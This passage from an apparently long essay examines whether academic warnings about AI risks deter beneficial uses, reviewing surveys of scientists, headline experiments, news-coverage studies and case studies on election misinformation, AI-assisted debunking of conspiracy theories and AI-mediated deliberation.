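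According to Stanford HAI, most scientific AI models come from universities and government institutions, whereas companies dominate general-purpose AI. Academics are therefore building many of the tools for weather forecasting, chemistry and biology, though they are mostly not the same academics who are said to dwell on AI's threats. If alarm in ethics journals were reducing the funding or staff available for such work, the shortage should show in these laboratories.

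### Did extinction take money from bias?

An analysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2023, after AI extinction risk had become a mainstream subject, tested the "distraction argument", which holds that concern about extinction draws attention away from present harms such as biased algorithms. Its author, who works on AI governance and is closer to the camp concerned about extinction, complained that people on both sides were asserting or denying this argument without evidence, and collected five kinds of evidence to test it.

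One indicator was policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, privacy and job losses, although three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit were on subjects related to existential risk. Another was the precedent of environmentalism, where it is unclear whether concern about climate change ever distracted anyone from air pollution. A third was the number of people following prominent AI ethicists on Twitter, which grew faster during and after the burst of attention to extinction risk than before it.

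The fourth indicator was funding. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 ($114,000 a year) and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023 (about $443,000 a year). Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. Ten American philanthropies also announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, with no timetable. However, the list shows no renewal of the two-year, $1 million grant that the MacArthur Foundation gave the institute in 2021. Grants take months to arrange, so those awarded in 2023 may reflect decisions made before the alarm.

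The most ambitious test used Google searches. General interest in AI drives searches for both extinction and bias, so both could rise even if one were drawing attention away from the other. The test therefore used a statistical model that held general interest in AI constant and estimated whether extra interest in existential risk went with more or less interest in each of 14 topics, critics and organisations. For ten of them, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Interest in the linguist Emily Bender and in the Algorithmic Justice League seemed to rise, while interest in copyright seemed to fall by 0.3 standard deviations.

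The author named copyright as the one possible exception among present harms, but the effect on searches for "AI ethics" was also slightly negative in the published estimates, at about a tenth of a standard deviation, with a margin of error that excluded zero. Searches for AI ethics still rose over the period. If the model is right, they would have risen slightly more without the talk of extinction, which would be mild crowding out.

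The author conceded that the model may well be wrong. It assumes that nothing except general interest in AI affects both kinds of search. A congressional hearing where one witness warns of extinction and another of discrimination would violate that assumption. The author concluded that the five strands of evidence together give some reason to doubt that concern about extinction had distracted people from present harms so far. Arguing about the size of the risks, the author added, would be a better use of everyone's time.

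This was a test of whether worry about one risk displaces worry about another. Readers who become worried about AI in general might well take an interest in both risks, but there is no similar reason to expect them to look up AI tutoring. The same method would work for beneficial uses, with searches for tutoring programs or grants for medical translation as the outcomes, and it would have the same weaknesses.

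### What scientists say, and what they do

If alarm deters research, it would have to do so by influencing scientists, so surveys of them are a natural place to look for this effect. Survey results on how scientists feel about AI vary widely, mostly because the respondents differ.

In a Pew Research Center (2025) survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the American public. Among the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public. Pew drew its experts from authors and presenters at AI conferences, who have mostly chosen to build careers on the technology. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) put a wider set of questions to more than 4,000 AI researchers, because they suspected that a few powerful voices,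 with extreme promises and threats, were dominating the public debate and might not represent the field.

Scientists outside AI are more pessimistic. Schneier and Sanders cite an Arizona State University survey in which 232 scientists were more concerned than excited about generative AI in daily life, by nearly three to one. The survey ran in the autumn of 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, and covered six fields from chemistry to public health. Arroyo-Machado, Ma and colleagues (2025) report in the journal article on the survey, *Generative AI and academic scientists in US universities*, that 78% were very or extremely concerned about misinformation, but only 24% about job losses. Of the scientists first approached, 7.5% joined the panel, and 30% of the panel members invited to this survey gave usable answers, for a cumulative response rate of 2.2%. The researchers found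 few differences between the respondents and the original list in the characteristics they could check, but the list did not include attitudes to AI.

The survey also included an experiment. All the scientists chose between options for regulating generative AI, but some first read a phrase about its "possible ethical and unintended consequences". When the options included a moderate one, 8% of those who had not read the phrase wanted a ban until researchers had studied the consequences, compared with 28% of those who had. Without a moderate option, the phrase made little difference, with support for a ban at 50% and 55%. The groups had only about 50 to 80 people each, but the results suggest that even scientists' opinions on AI can shift when a question reminds them of risk, though an opinion about regulation is very different from a choice of research topic.

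Many of the worried scientists used AI anyway. Of the Arizona State sample, 65% had tried generative AI. According to the article's abstract, all of these had used it in teaching or research, but in the article's own breakdown only 40% of the sample had done so, and another 25% had used it only for other things. Of those who had used it for research, 84% expected to continue, while 41% of the others had no intention of starting. That 41% could include people put off by warnings and people who had looked at the early chatbots and seen nothing useful for their work.

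A 2026 poll by the journal Nature found the same mixture on a larger scale. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, 48% of the 1,907 scientists who responded felt negative about AI and 30% felt positive. While 63% thought the risks of using AI tools to help analyse data and literature outweighed the benefits, almost 60% believed they would fall behind without such tools, which Nature called a fear of missing out. Aiken (2026) also describes heavy pressure on researchers to adopt AI, and cites a global survey in which the share using it rose from 37% in 2024 to 58% in 2025. Competition with colleagues seems to outweigh any discouraging effect of warnings about AI.

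A survey by the publisher Wiley of nearly 5,000 researchers in more than 70 countries offers a possible sign that scientists are being deterred from using AI. The Decoder's *Scientists see potential in AI but hesitate to embrace it, survey finds* reports that more than half considered AI more efficient for certain tasks, but only 45% of the first 1,043 respondents used AI tools in their research. Academic warnings could explain some of that reluctance, but so could poor training, since only 27% of researchers in the survey that Aiken cites thought theirs was adequate. The figures also don't distinguish scientists who avoid commercial chatbots to protect patients' records from those who have been scared away from harmless tools.

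Surveys by AI companies report more positive results. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists and found that nearly half used AI every day and only 7% used it rarely or never. On average they reported saving nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put into more research. The researchers recruited participants through online panels, where, as Hall notes, frequent AI users may be over-represented. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports that 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The respondents were scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers, so their optimism is unsurprising.

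The Google study is more informative about what holds useful work back. About 41% of the scientists it surveyed said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. Of those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. A biologist with more AI-generated ideas than the laboratory can test needs technicians and equipment, so where a promising medical use is stuck at this stage, alarm about AI is unlikely to be the cause.

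Enthusiastic use of AI can narrow what researchers choose to study. The scientists in the Google survey reported a shift towards safer questions, and Hao and colleagues found that AI shrinks the range of topics that science covers as a whole. A useful but unfashionable application could therefore lose researchers even if alarm about AI played no part.

All of these surveys measure whether scientists use AI as a tool, but the crowding-out claim is about whether scientists develop, test and publicise uses that would help other people. A chemist who polishes every paper with a chatbot would count as an adopter in these surveys, even if they had decided, after reading about biased algorithms, not to join a project on AI for rural clinics.

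### The study that would settle it

To isolate the effect of risk-focused writing on what scientists study, researchers would need to find scientists who have read different amounts of it but are otherwise largely similar, then track what they go on to study. Comparing worried scientists with optimistic ones would not isolate that effect, because a person who dislikes AI will both read more criticism of it and avoid working on it.

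A funder with a programme for public-interest uses of AI could cheaply run a fairly good test of whether warnings about risk deter scientists from such work. It could send the call for proposals to several thousand eligible scientists and include a short, accurate review of the relevant risks in a randomly chosen half of the messages. It could then compare how many people in each half applied, what they proposed and whether their proposals dealt with the risks. Fewer applications from the scientists who received the review would be direct evidence of deterrence. If both halves applied in equal numbers and those who received the review wrote better proposals, the warnings would have helped.

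One email is a small influence compared with a career of reading, so a null result would not rule out a slower effect. Grant records could help test for one, because applicants who narrowly win safety funding should be much like those who narrowly miss it. If the winners went on to publish fewer papers on beneficial uses, safety research would have displaced some of that work. This would measure the effect of funding rather than of what people read, but it would at least replace the assumption behind the 9% limit with an estimate.

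## How readers respond: experiments and opinion surveys

Warnings about AI can displace its beneficial uses only by taking up researchers' time or by changing what readers think or do. Several experiments have tested how the public reacts to such warnings. Researchers ran the largest to settle a dispute among people worried about AI over whether talk of human extinction makes readers care less about the harms AI already causes.

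### The distraction argument

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The journal Nature responded with an editorial telling people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", a demand the essay *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. In Scientific American, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender also asked readers to focus on real harm instead of hype about the end of humanity. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords gave policymakers similar advice but accepted that nobody could rule out catastrophic risks.

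Critics rarely spell out how the distraction would work. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from popular articles as two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems.
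2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it is real, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. They found little sign that politicians had shifted their attention to the distant future. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. They deny that attention is always zero-sum, though they accept that some trade-offs may exist. For example, a developer worried about bias might focus on cleaning up training data, which may do nothing to prevent a loss of control over AI.

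Their evidence that attention to current harms has held up comes largely from the 2023 Effective Altruism Forum analysis described in the previous section, so the two sources are not independent. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Their three questions are still good ones, and they also apply to the claim that alarm displaces interest in benefits.

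### What extinction headlines did to other worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract individual readers. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

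In each study, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about what AI could do for people, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Not every study used all three measures.

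The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
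|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. The only decrease, in perceived impact in Study 2, is also the largest change in the table. Study 3, which was bigger, did not reproduce it. Based on a calculation from the published figures, Study 3's result for impact is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. This range allows for a slight distraction effect but not a large one, at least immediately after reading.

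Hoes concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. A reader can easily worry about two things at once, but a regulator with ten staff has to choose what they work on.

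Worries about AI probably reinforce each other in most people's minds, since explaining one way a technology could hurt people seldom makes its other dangers look smaller. Many remedies also help with more than one danger. For example, a law requiring developers to test their systems could help catch both bias and dangerous capabilities. But a fixed budget forces a choice, and in politics, if someone lists five worries, opponents may attack the weakest and ignore the rest. Some worries also call for opposite remedies. People who fear losing control of AI may want a few closely supervised developers, which would alarm people who fear concentrated power.

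Readers could still lose interest in AI's benefits. If reading about extinction makes AI as a whole look worse to them, they could worry more about bias and job losses as well as extinction, and see the benefits as smaller.

Hoes and Gilardi collected the data needed to check whether alarming headlines change how people rate AI's benefits. They had one group read about benefits, and they asked participants to rate positive outcomes as well as harms. In Study 3, participants considered benefits more likely than existential risks. But the article's text gives no estimate of how the headlines about extinction or immediate harms changed the ratings of benefits. Since the data and code are public, another researcher could calculate one fairly easily.

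### How a danger can make benefits look smaller

Long before ChatGPT, psychologists had found that people who consider a technology risky usually think it does little good, and vice versa. Actual risks and benefits should, if anything, go together across technologies, because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless.

In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology by their general feeling about it. Someone who dislikes nuclear power, for example, will rate its risks as high and its benefits as low without considering them separately. The researchers called this shortcut the affect heuristic, using "affect" in the psychological sense of a feeling that something is good or bad.

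In their first experiment, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and pesticides. Half of them had only about five seconds for each rating. The average correlation between risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. The negative correlation was stronger when people had less time to weigh pros and cons, as the theory predicts.

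The second experiment bears more directly on what risk-focused writing does. Finucane and colleagues asked 213 students in Oregon to rate nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives before and after reading short texts about them. Each student read only about risks or only about benefits. A text about nuclear power's good safety record lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. The text also raised the benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although it gave no information about benefits.

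Results varied a lot around these averages. The texts moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 Americans and Britons, using better statistics. People lowered their ratings of a technology's benefits by about one point out of ten after reading that it was dangerous, and raised them by about 0.7 after reading that it was safe. All the predictions held except one, that news of small benefits would make a technology look riskier.

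This is good evidence that a one-sided text about risk can reduce perceived benefits, even if every sentence in it is true. But Efendic and colleagues note that neither experiment shows that feelings cause the change. Participants may simply take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good.

Neither experiment was about AI, and surveys suggest that the pattern may not hold for all uses of AI. In *Gauging support for autonomous delivery drones powered by artificial intelligence*, a survey in Singapore, people who considered the drones risky did not rate their benefits lower, and perceived benefits mattered considerably more than perceived risks. *Ethical concerns toward medical artificial intelligence and acceptance intentions* found that people who saw more risk in medical AI had more favourable attitudes to it, which surprised the researchers. People who have thought hard about a medical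 tool may notice both its uses and its faults. But these findings are correlations, so they don't show how reading a frightening article would have affected the same people's views.

### Texts about AI

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) came closest to testing whether a text about harm reduces support for a useful application of AI. It divided 2,142 Americans into a control group and four groups that each read a different short text. Two texts described how AI could save energy, and two described how much energy it uses. In each pair, one text attributed the information to a scientist and the other to a journalist.

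The table gives the change in points compared with the control group, combining the scientist and journalist versions. The scales for environmental impact, regulation and thermostats ran from −100 to 100.

| Outcome | After the text on benefits | After the text on harms |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI is good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Belief that AI is good for humanity | no clear effect | −10.5 |
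| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | no clear effect | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Preference for an AI thermostat over a traditional one | +11.2 | no clear effect |
| Intention to use AI in future | no clear effect | −9.3 |

A text about AI's energy use therefore made people less keen to subsidise a use of AI that saves energy. Proponents of the crowding-out claim fear this sort of effect, but it was small and was statistically significant only when Brodeur and colleagues adjusted for respondents' characteristics. The text about benefits had more than twice as much effect on support for the subsidy, perhaps because it was about energy efficiency in buildings, the purpose of the subsidy, whereas the text about harms was about AI more generally.

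Only the text about harms had the broader effect of changing what people expected AI to do for humanity. But the text about benefits, which was about heating a building, also had an effect outside its subject, making people more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription.

Brodeur and colleagues conclude from the results on household appliances that "optimism sells, but pessimism does not deter adoption". The last row of the table seems to conflict with this. A person choosing an imaginary thermostat may care mostly about the thermostat, while a bad impression of AI can more easily affect answers about using AI in general. Both results are stated intentions, and nobody checked what people later bought or used.

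It made almost no difference whether the text cited a scientist or a journalist. If that holds more widely, a professor's warning affects each reader about as much as a reporter's, but reporters have far more readers.

An earlier American experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, found more support for AI among people who read about it as social progress than among those who read about it as a Pandora's box. Pictures of menacing film robots had no effect by themselves, but they changed the effect of the texts. Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance*, gave people scenarios involving a loss to society, a conflict between technology and ethics, or a loss of their own property. All three reduced acceptance of generative AI, and the loss of property reduced it most. An article on fraud might therefore put off more users than one on fairness,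 the most common subject in the ethics literature.

### Which warnings mobilise people

Campaigners also have reason to test which warnings work. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI risks on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk came last in every demographic group.

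Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Search data fit the last explanation. Despite years of publicity, few people searched for "AI extinction", and searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Parents can imagine losing a child more easily than they can imagine a takeover by machines.

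The paper is part of a campaign. Two of its four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans focused on AI safety. The other two work at the communications agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They want public pressure for regulation and take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail, which makes the finding somewhat more believable. However, people can believe a message without being mobilised by it.

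The trend in public concern about extinction is unclear even from campaigners' accounts. The paper describes concern about losing control of AI as steady at around 60% in various polls. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on how to talk about AI risk, cites a Seismic Foundation finding that concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The two accounts are very unlikely to be based on the same survey question.

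A longer argument can have a much larger effect on people who choose to hear it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk and discussion. The median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and people who had known less about the subject tended to change their minds more. The survey had no comparison group, and an audience with a starting median of 50% is very different from the general public, though it may resemble the readership of a book or journal article on existential risk.

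Average public opinion could therefore overlook the people with the most influence. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, which brought talented people into AI companies, universities and government. An argument that has little effect on most voters can still influence what a ministry or foundation funds.

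If Trippenbach and colleagues are right about the wider public, proponents of the crowding-out claim should worry more about warnings of everyday harms than about warnings of extinction. A warning that AI endangers children is more likely than one about extinction to turn parents against a good tutoring program, but it is also more likely to get the program fixed.

### What the news stresses

Most people who encounter academic warnings about AI do so through the news. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles that news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find articles that described a good or bad effect of AI, and then to summarise the bad effects.

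The model identified some effect in 32,439 articles and a negative effect in 16,312, which is about half of the articles that described any effect and 38% of the whole collection. Allaham and colleagues did not measure positive coverage, but these totals suggest that many articles described effects without mentioning harm.

Among the 16,312 articles with a negative effect, 50.6% mentioned risks to society, especially economic harm and political deception. Another 32.9% mentioned legal problems or threats to rights, such as privacy violations and discrimination. Only 7.2% mentioned existential risk, and 1.9% mentioned environmental harm. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% of their articles versus 6.8%) and covered the environment much less often.

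These shares are approximate because paywalls and missing pages excluded about three quarters of the selected articles, and the model put about 15% of the 1,060 summaries checked in a plainly wrong category. Even so, the share for existential risk is far below those for jobs and deception, so it is unlikely to have driven present harms out of the news.

The tone of news coverage of AI varies by region. *The guarded engagement loop* cites a large study of global reporting in which most AI headlines were neutral, but negative ones outnumbered positive ones. Outlets in the global North framed AI negatively more often, in about 24% of cases, while those in the global South emphasized innovation more. The Chilean press moved from concern to optimism after the launch of ChatGPT, according to *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press*. Academic research on AI safety was growing quickly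 at the time, so journalists there were evidently not just reflecting the tone of the journals.

### Optimism outside the West

Public opinion differs in a similar way. In Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index Report, 83% of people in China and 80% in Indonesia saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. Some of the gap may come from online polling, which tends to over-represent educated city-dwellers in poorer countries. But the gap is too wide to blame mainly on academic papers, which people can read in Indonesia as well as in the Netherlands. Economic growth, trust in government and experience with earlier technology probably explain much more of it.

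Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University, defends this optimism in *From Pessimism to Promise* (2024). Arora argues that young people in the global South have good reason to be hopeful about digital technology, because it offers them opportunities that older institutions have denied them. On this view, pessimism does little harm to people who already have good alternatives. A student with a private tutor loses little by avoiding an AI tutor, but a student in an overcrowded school may lose the only individual help available.

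If Arora is right, Western academics who write mainly about threats could mislead funders and designers about what most of the world's users want. But a technology that users are optimistic about may still be unsafe, and people with few alternatives may also have less protection when it fails. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy countries' concern with existential risk overlooks people who are suffering now, and warns that misinformation could do much more damage in the global South. The paper is probably compatible with Arora's complaint about Western priorities, but it still focuses on risk because it calls for more attention to harm in poorer countries.

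### Worry alongside use

In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 48.6% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, while 34.7% considered it that risky for the average American.

Such worry has not prevented mass adoption. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. Many people evidently think AI is bad for society but useful to them.

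Using AI may also counteract some of the effect of what people read about it. *Rage Against the Machine* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain. Those who tried generative AI became more positive about it and felt no more at risk themselves. They were also more supportive of progressive social policy, so liking the technology did not make them indifferent to its effects on society.

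However, the number of users does not show how many people stayed away. The total could be 1.2 billion whether fear deterred nobody or a hundred million people. Worry could also affect how people use AI rather than whether they use it. *The guarded engagement loop* suggests that users who see rapid, uncertain change may limit their engagement. The total would still include these cautious users, even if they got little out of a chatbot.

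The total is even less informative about public-interest uses that need an institution's money or approval, because those uses depend more on the opinions of funders and officials than on public opinion.

### Why five headlines cannot stand in for years of reading

All the experiments on headlines and short texts measure the effect of adding messages to what participants have already read. Even the Americans in Hoes and Gilardi's control group, who read nothing in the study, had by 2024 lived through more than a year of news about ChatGPT. If earlier warnings had already produced most of their effect, five more headlines would change little, and the experiment would underestimate the total effect of such warnings.

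Short experiments could also overestimate the effect of framing. Participants usually answer immediately after reading, when the text is fresh and nobody has contradicted it. In ordinary life they might forget it by evening, or read about a medical breakthrough the next day. According to a review of longer experiments cited in the Chilean study, the effects of news framing last beyond the first exposure. That is a reason to take the short experiments seriously, but it doesn't show that the effects last for a career.

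Surveys that follow the same people over time can cover longer periods. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues surveyed a national panel of Americans and found that reading technology news predicted later changes in support for AI. It also predicted that people would describe AI both as social progress and as a Pandora's box, so regular readers had picked up hopes as well as fears. But people choose their news, and someone who is already becoming interested in AI will read more about it, which can look like an effect of reading.

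Academic writing differs from headlines in form as well as quantity. A paper gives reasons and evidence, and its readers are often people whose job is to criticize it. An ethicist who reads fifty papers on algorithmic bias may become more worried, or may learn which hiring tools work well enough to recommend. Experiments in which members of the public rate headlines for a small payment cannot show which response is more common. Researchers have separately tested AI messages on legislators, who are closer to the people who would have to act on such papers.

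A university could run a better test in its own classrooms. In a course on AI and society taught to several hundred students in small groups, it could randomly assign some groups a reading list mainly about harms, and others an equally rigorous list that gave equal space to harms and beneficial uses. At the end of the course, and again two years later, it could ask students to rate particular applications and record their dissertation topics and first jobs. If the students who read mainly about harms were less likely to work on useful applications, that would be direct evidence of crowding out. But they might also be more likely to work on making those applications safe, which would be hard to count as neglect.

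## Three case studies: persuasion, schooling and software security

Warnings about AI can stop, delay or improve a particular use even while totals for papers and grants keep rising. Following a single capability with both harmful and beneficial uses makes these effects easier to see. A chatbot that changes people's minds can mislead voters or correct false beliefs. One that answers homework questions can do a pupil's work or explain it, and one that finds software flaws can help intruders or the people who fix them.

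### Fears for the 2024 elections

Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, journalists and researchers were warning that AI-generated falsehoods would overwhelm public debate. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, collected these warnings from scientific papers, news articles and social media, including a prediction of "tech-enabled Armageddon". They examined the arguments that generative AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing, and better tailored to each reader.

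They thought all three concerns were overblown. Misinformation was already abundant and easy to produce, and the people who consume a lot of it go looking for it, so extra supply would change little. Photoshop had long let anyone fake a convincing image. AI could also help reliable news outlets, which reach far more people. It would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news before the gains to misinformation outweighed the gains to reliable news. And a tailored message still has to reach its target, and generative AI does little to reduce the cost of that.

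They published this before the 2024 elections, so it was a forecast that could have proved wrong. Two of them, Simon and Altay, later checked it in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025). The table gives some of the counts they collected.

| What researchers or fact-checkers counted | Share made with AI |
|---|---|
| 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India | about 1% |
| Items that fact-checkers examined in Bangladesh | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
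| Examples of election misinformation that the News Literacy Project tracked in the United States | about 6% |
| Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms during elections worldwide | below 1% |
| 1,695 fact-checks by the organisation Logically Facts | 1.35% |

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute confirmed only 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in Britain's general election, and 11 in the French and European elections combined. All these counts omit fakes that nobody identified as AI-made, and Simon and Altay want much better data before anyone draws firm conclusions. But they argue convincingly that fakes that swayed large numbers of voters would have left clearer traces, such as odd gaps between polls and results. They think the evidence rules out strong effects on the elections, but not subtle ones.

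It is therefore fair to call the boldest predictions about 2024 alarmist. Defenders can reply that the warnings put people on their guard, as Hans Jonas argued in defence of prophets of doom. Simon and Altay accept that the alarm may have helped. But it probably isn't the main reason those predictions failed, because most of the obstacles to mass persuasion that they and Mercier described in 2023 would have existed even if no one had been vigilant. Academics contributed some of the alarm, but they had also published the correction a year before most of the votes.

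Simon and Altay worry that the alarm crowded out attention to the harassment of women with fake nudes, restrictive voter-ID laws, the intimidation of election officials and attacks on journalists. They don't include ways AI might inform voters or improve debate, and they call its positive effects on democracy "still very speculative". When they wrote that, researchers had already published two large experiments on such uses in the journal Science.

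### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each theory into a short statement, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. In the treatment group, the model then tried to refute each participant's evidence in a three-round conversation that lasted about eight minutes on average. The control group chatted with the model about an unrelated topic.

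The treatment lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation did in the first study, and by 12.3 points more in the second. More than a quarter of treated participants in the first study ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Belief had not significantly rebounded ten days or two months later. Belief fell even among people who considered the theory extremely important to their view of the world, though only by about six points.

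Many psychologists had attributed conspiracy beliefs to needs that facts cannot satisfy, such as a need for certainty or for feeling unique. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier attempts at debunking had failed because they did not address each believer's particular evidence. Few people can do that for every theory from the moon landing to COVID-19, so having a model do it is arguably an empowering use of AI. Although the researchers told the model which side to argue, it argued by supplying evidence, which participants could dispute in the conversation and check afterwards.

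The main finding looks sound, though some of the published figures may change slightly. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* announced in 2026 that Costello and colleagues had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had put stray rows into the public dataset. The corrected files they posted that September cover 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second, and the average reduction in belief is still about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

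While commentators were predicting that AI would flood the 2024 American election with lies, one follow-up used the same method to correct false claims about the 2020 election. Before the 2024 vote, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in 2020. Conversations with an AI system reduced their confidence in those claims, especially among the firmest believers. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports a lasting effect on antisemitic beliefs, and Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, describes newer work on emerging theories.

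### Helping groups agree

The other experiment in Science, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), was about disagreement rather than error. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, built a mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it on 5,734 people in Britain.

Members of a small group, usually five people, each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picked the winner. The members then criticised the winning statement in writing, and the system revised it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* points out one advantage of this design, which is that the minority's weight depends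 on the voting rule, so the choice of how much weight to give it is open to inspection.

To compare the system with people, the researchers randomly chose one member of each of 75 groups to mediate, trained them, and promised a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over briefly trained amateurs. A professional mediator might do better. The AI's statements were also longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

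The groups were less divided after the AI-mediated process than before it, whereas groups whose members only exchanged opinions were not. Tessler and colleagues repeated the exercise as a virtual citizens' assembly, with a sample chosen to resemble the British population, and got similar results. They warn that the method needs participants who are representative and willing to contribute in good faith. A lobby group that wrote hundreds of opinions could presumably skew the statement in its favour.

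A predecessor of the system dates from 2022, so their work began before the 2023 warnings about elections and continued through them.

### The same skill, told to mislead

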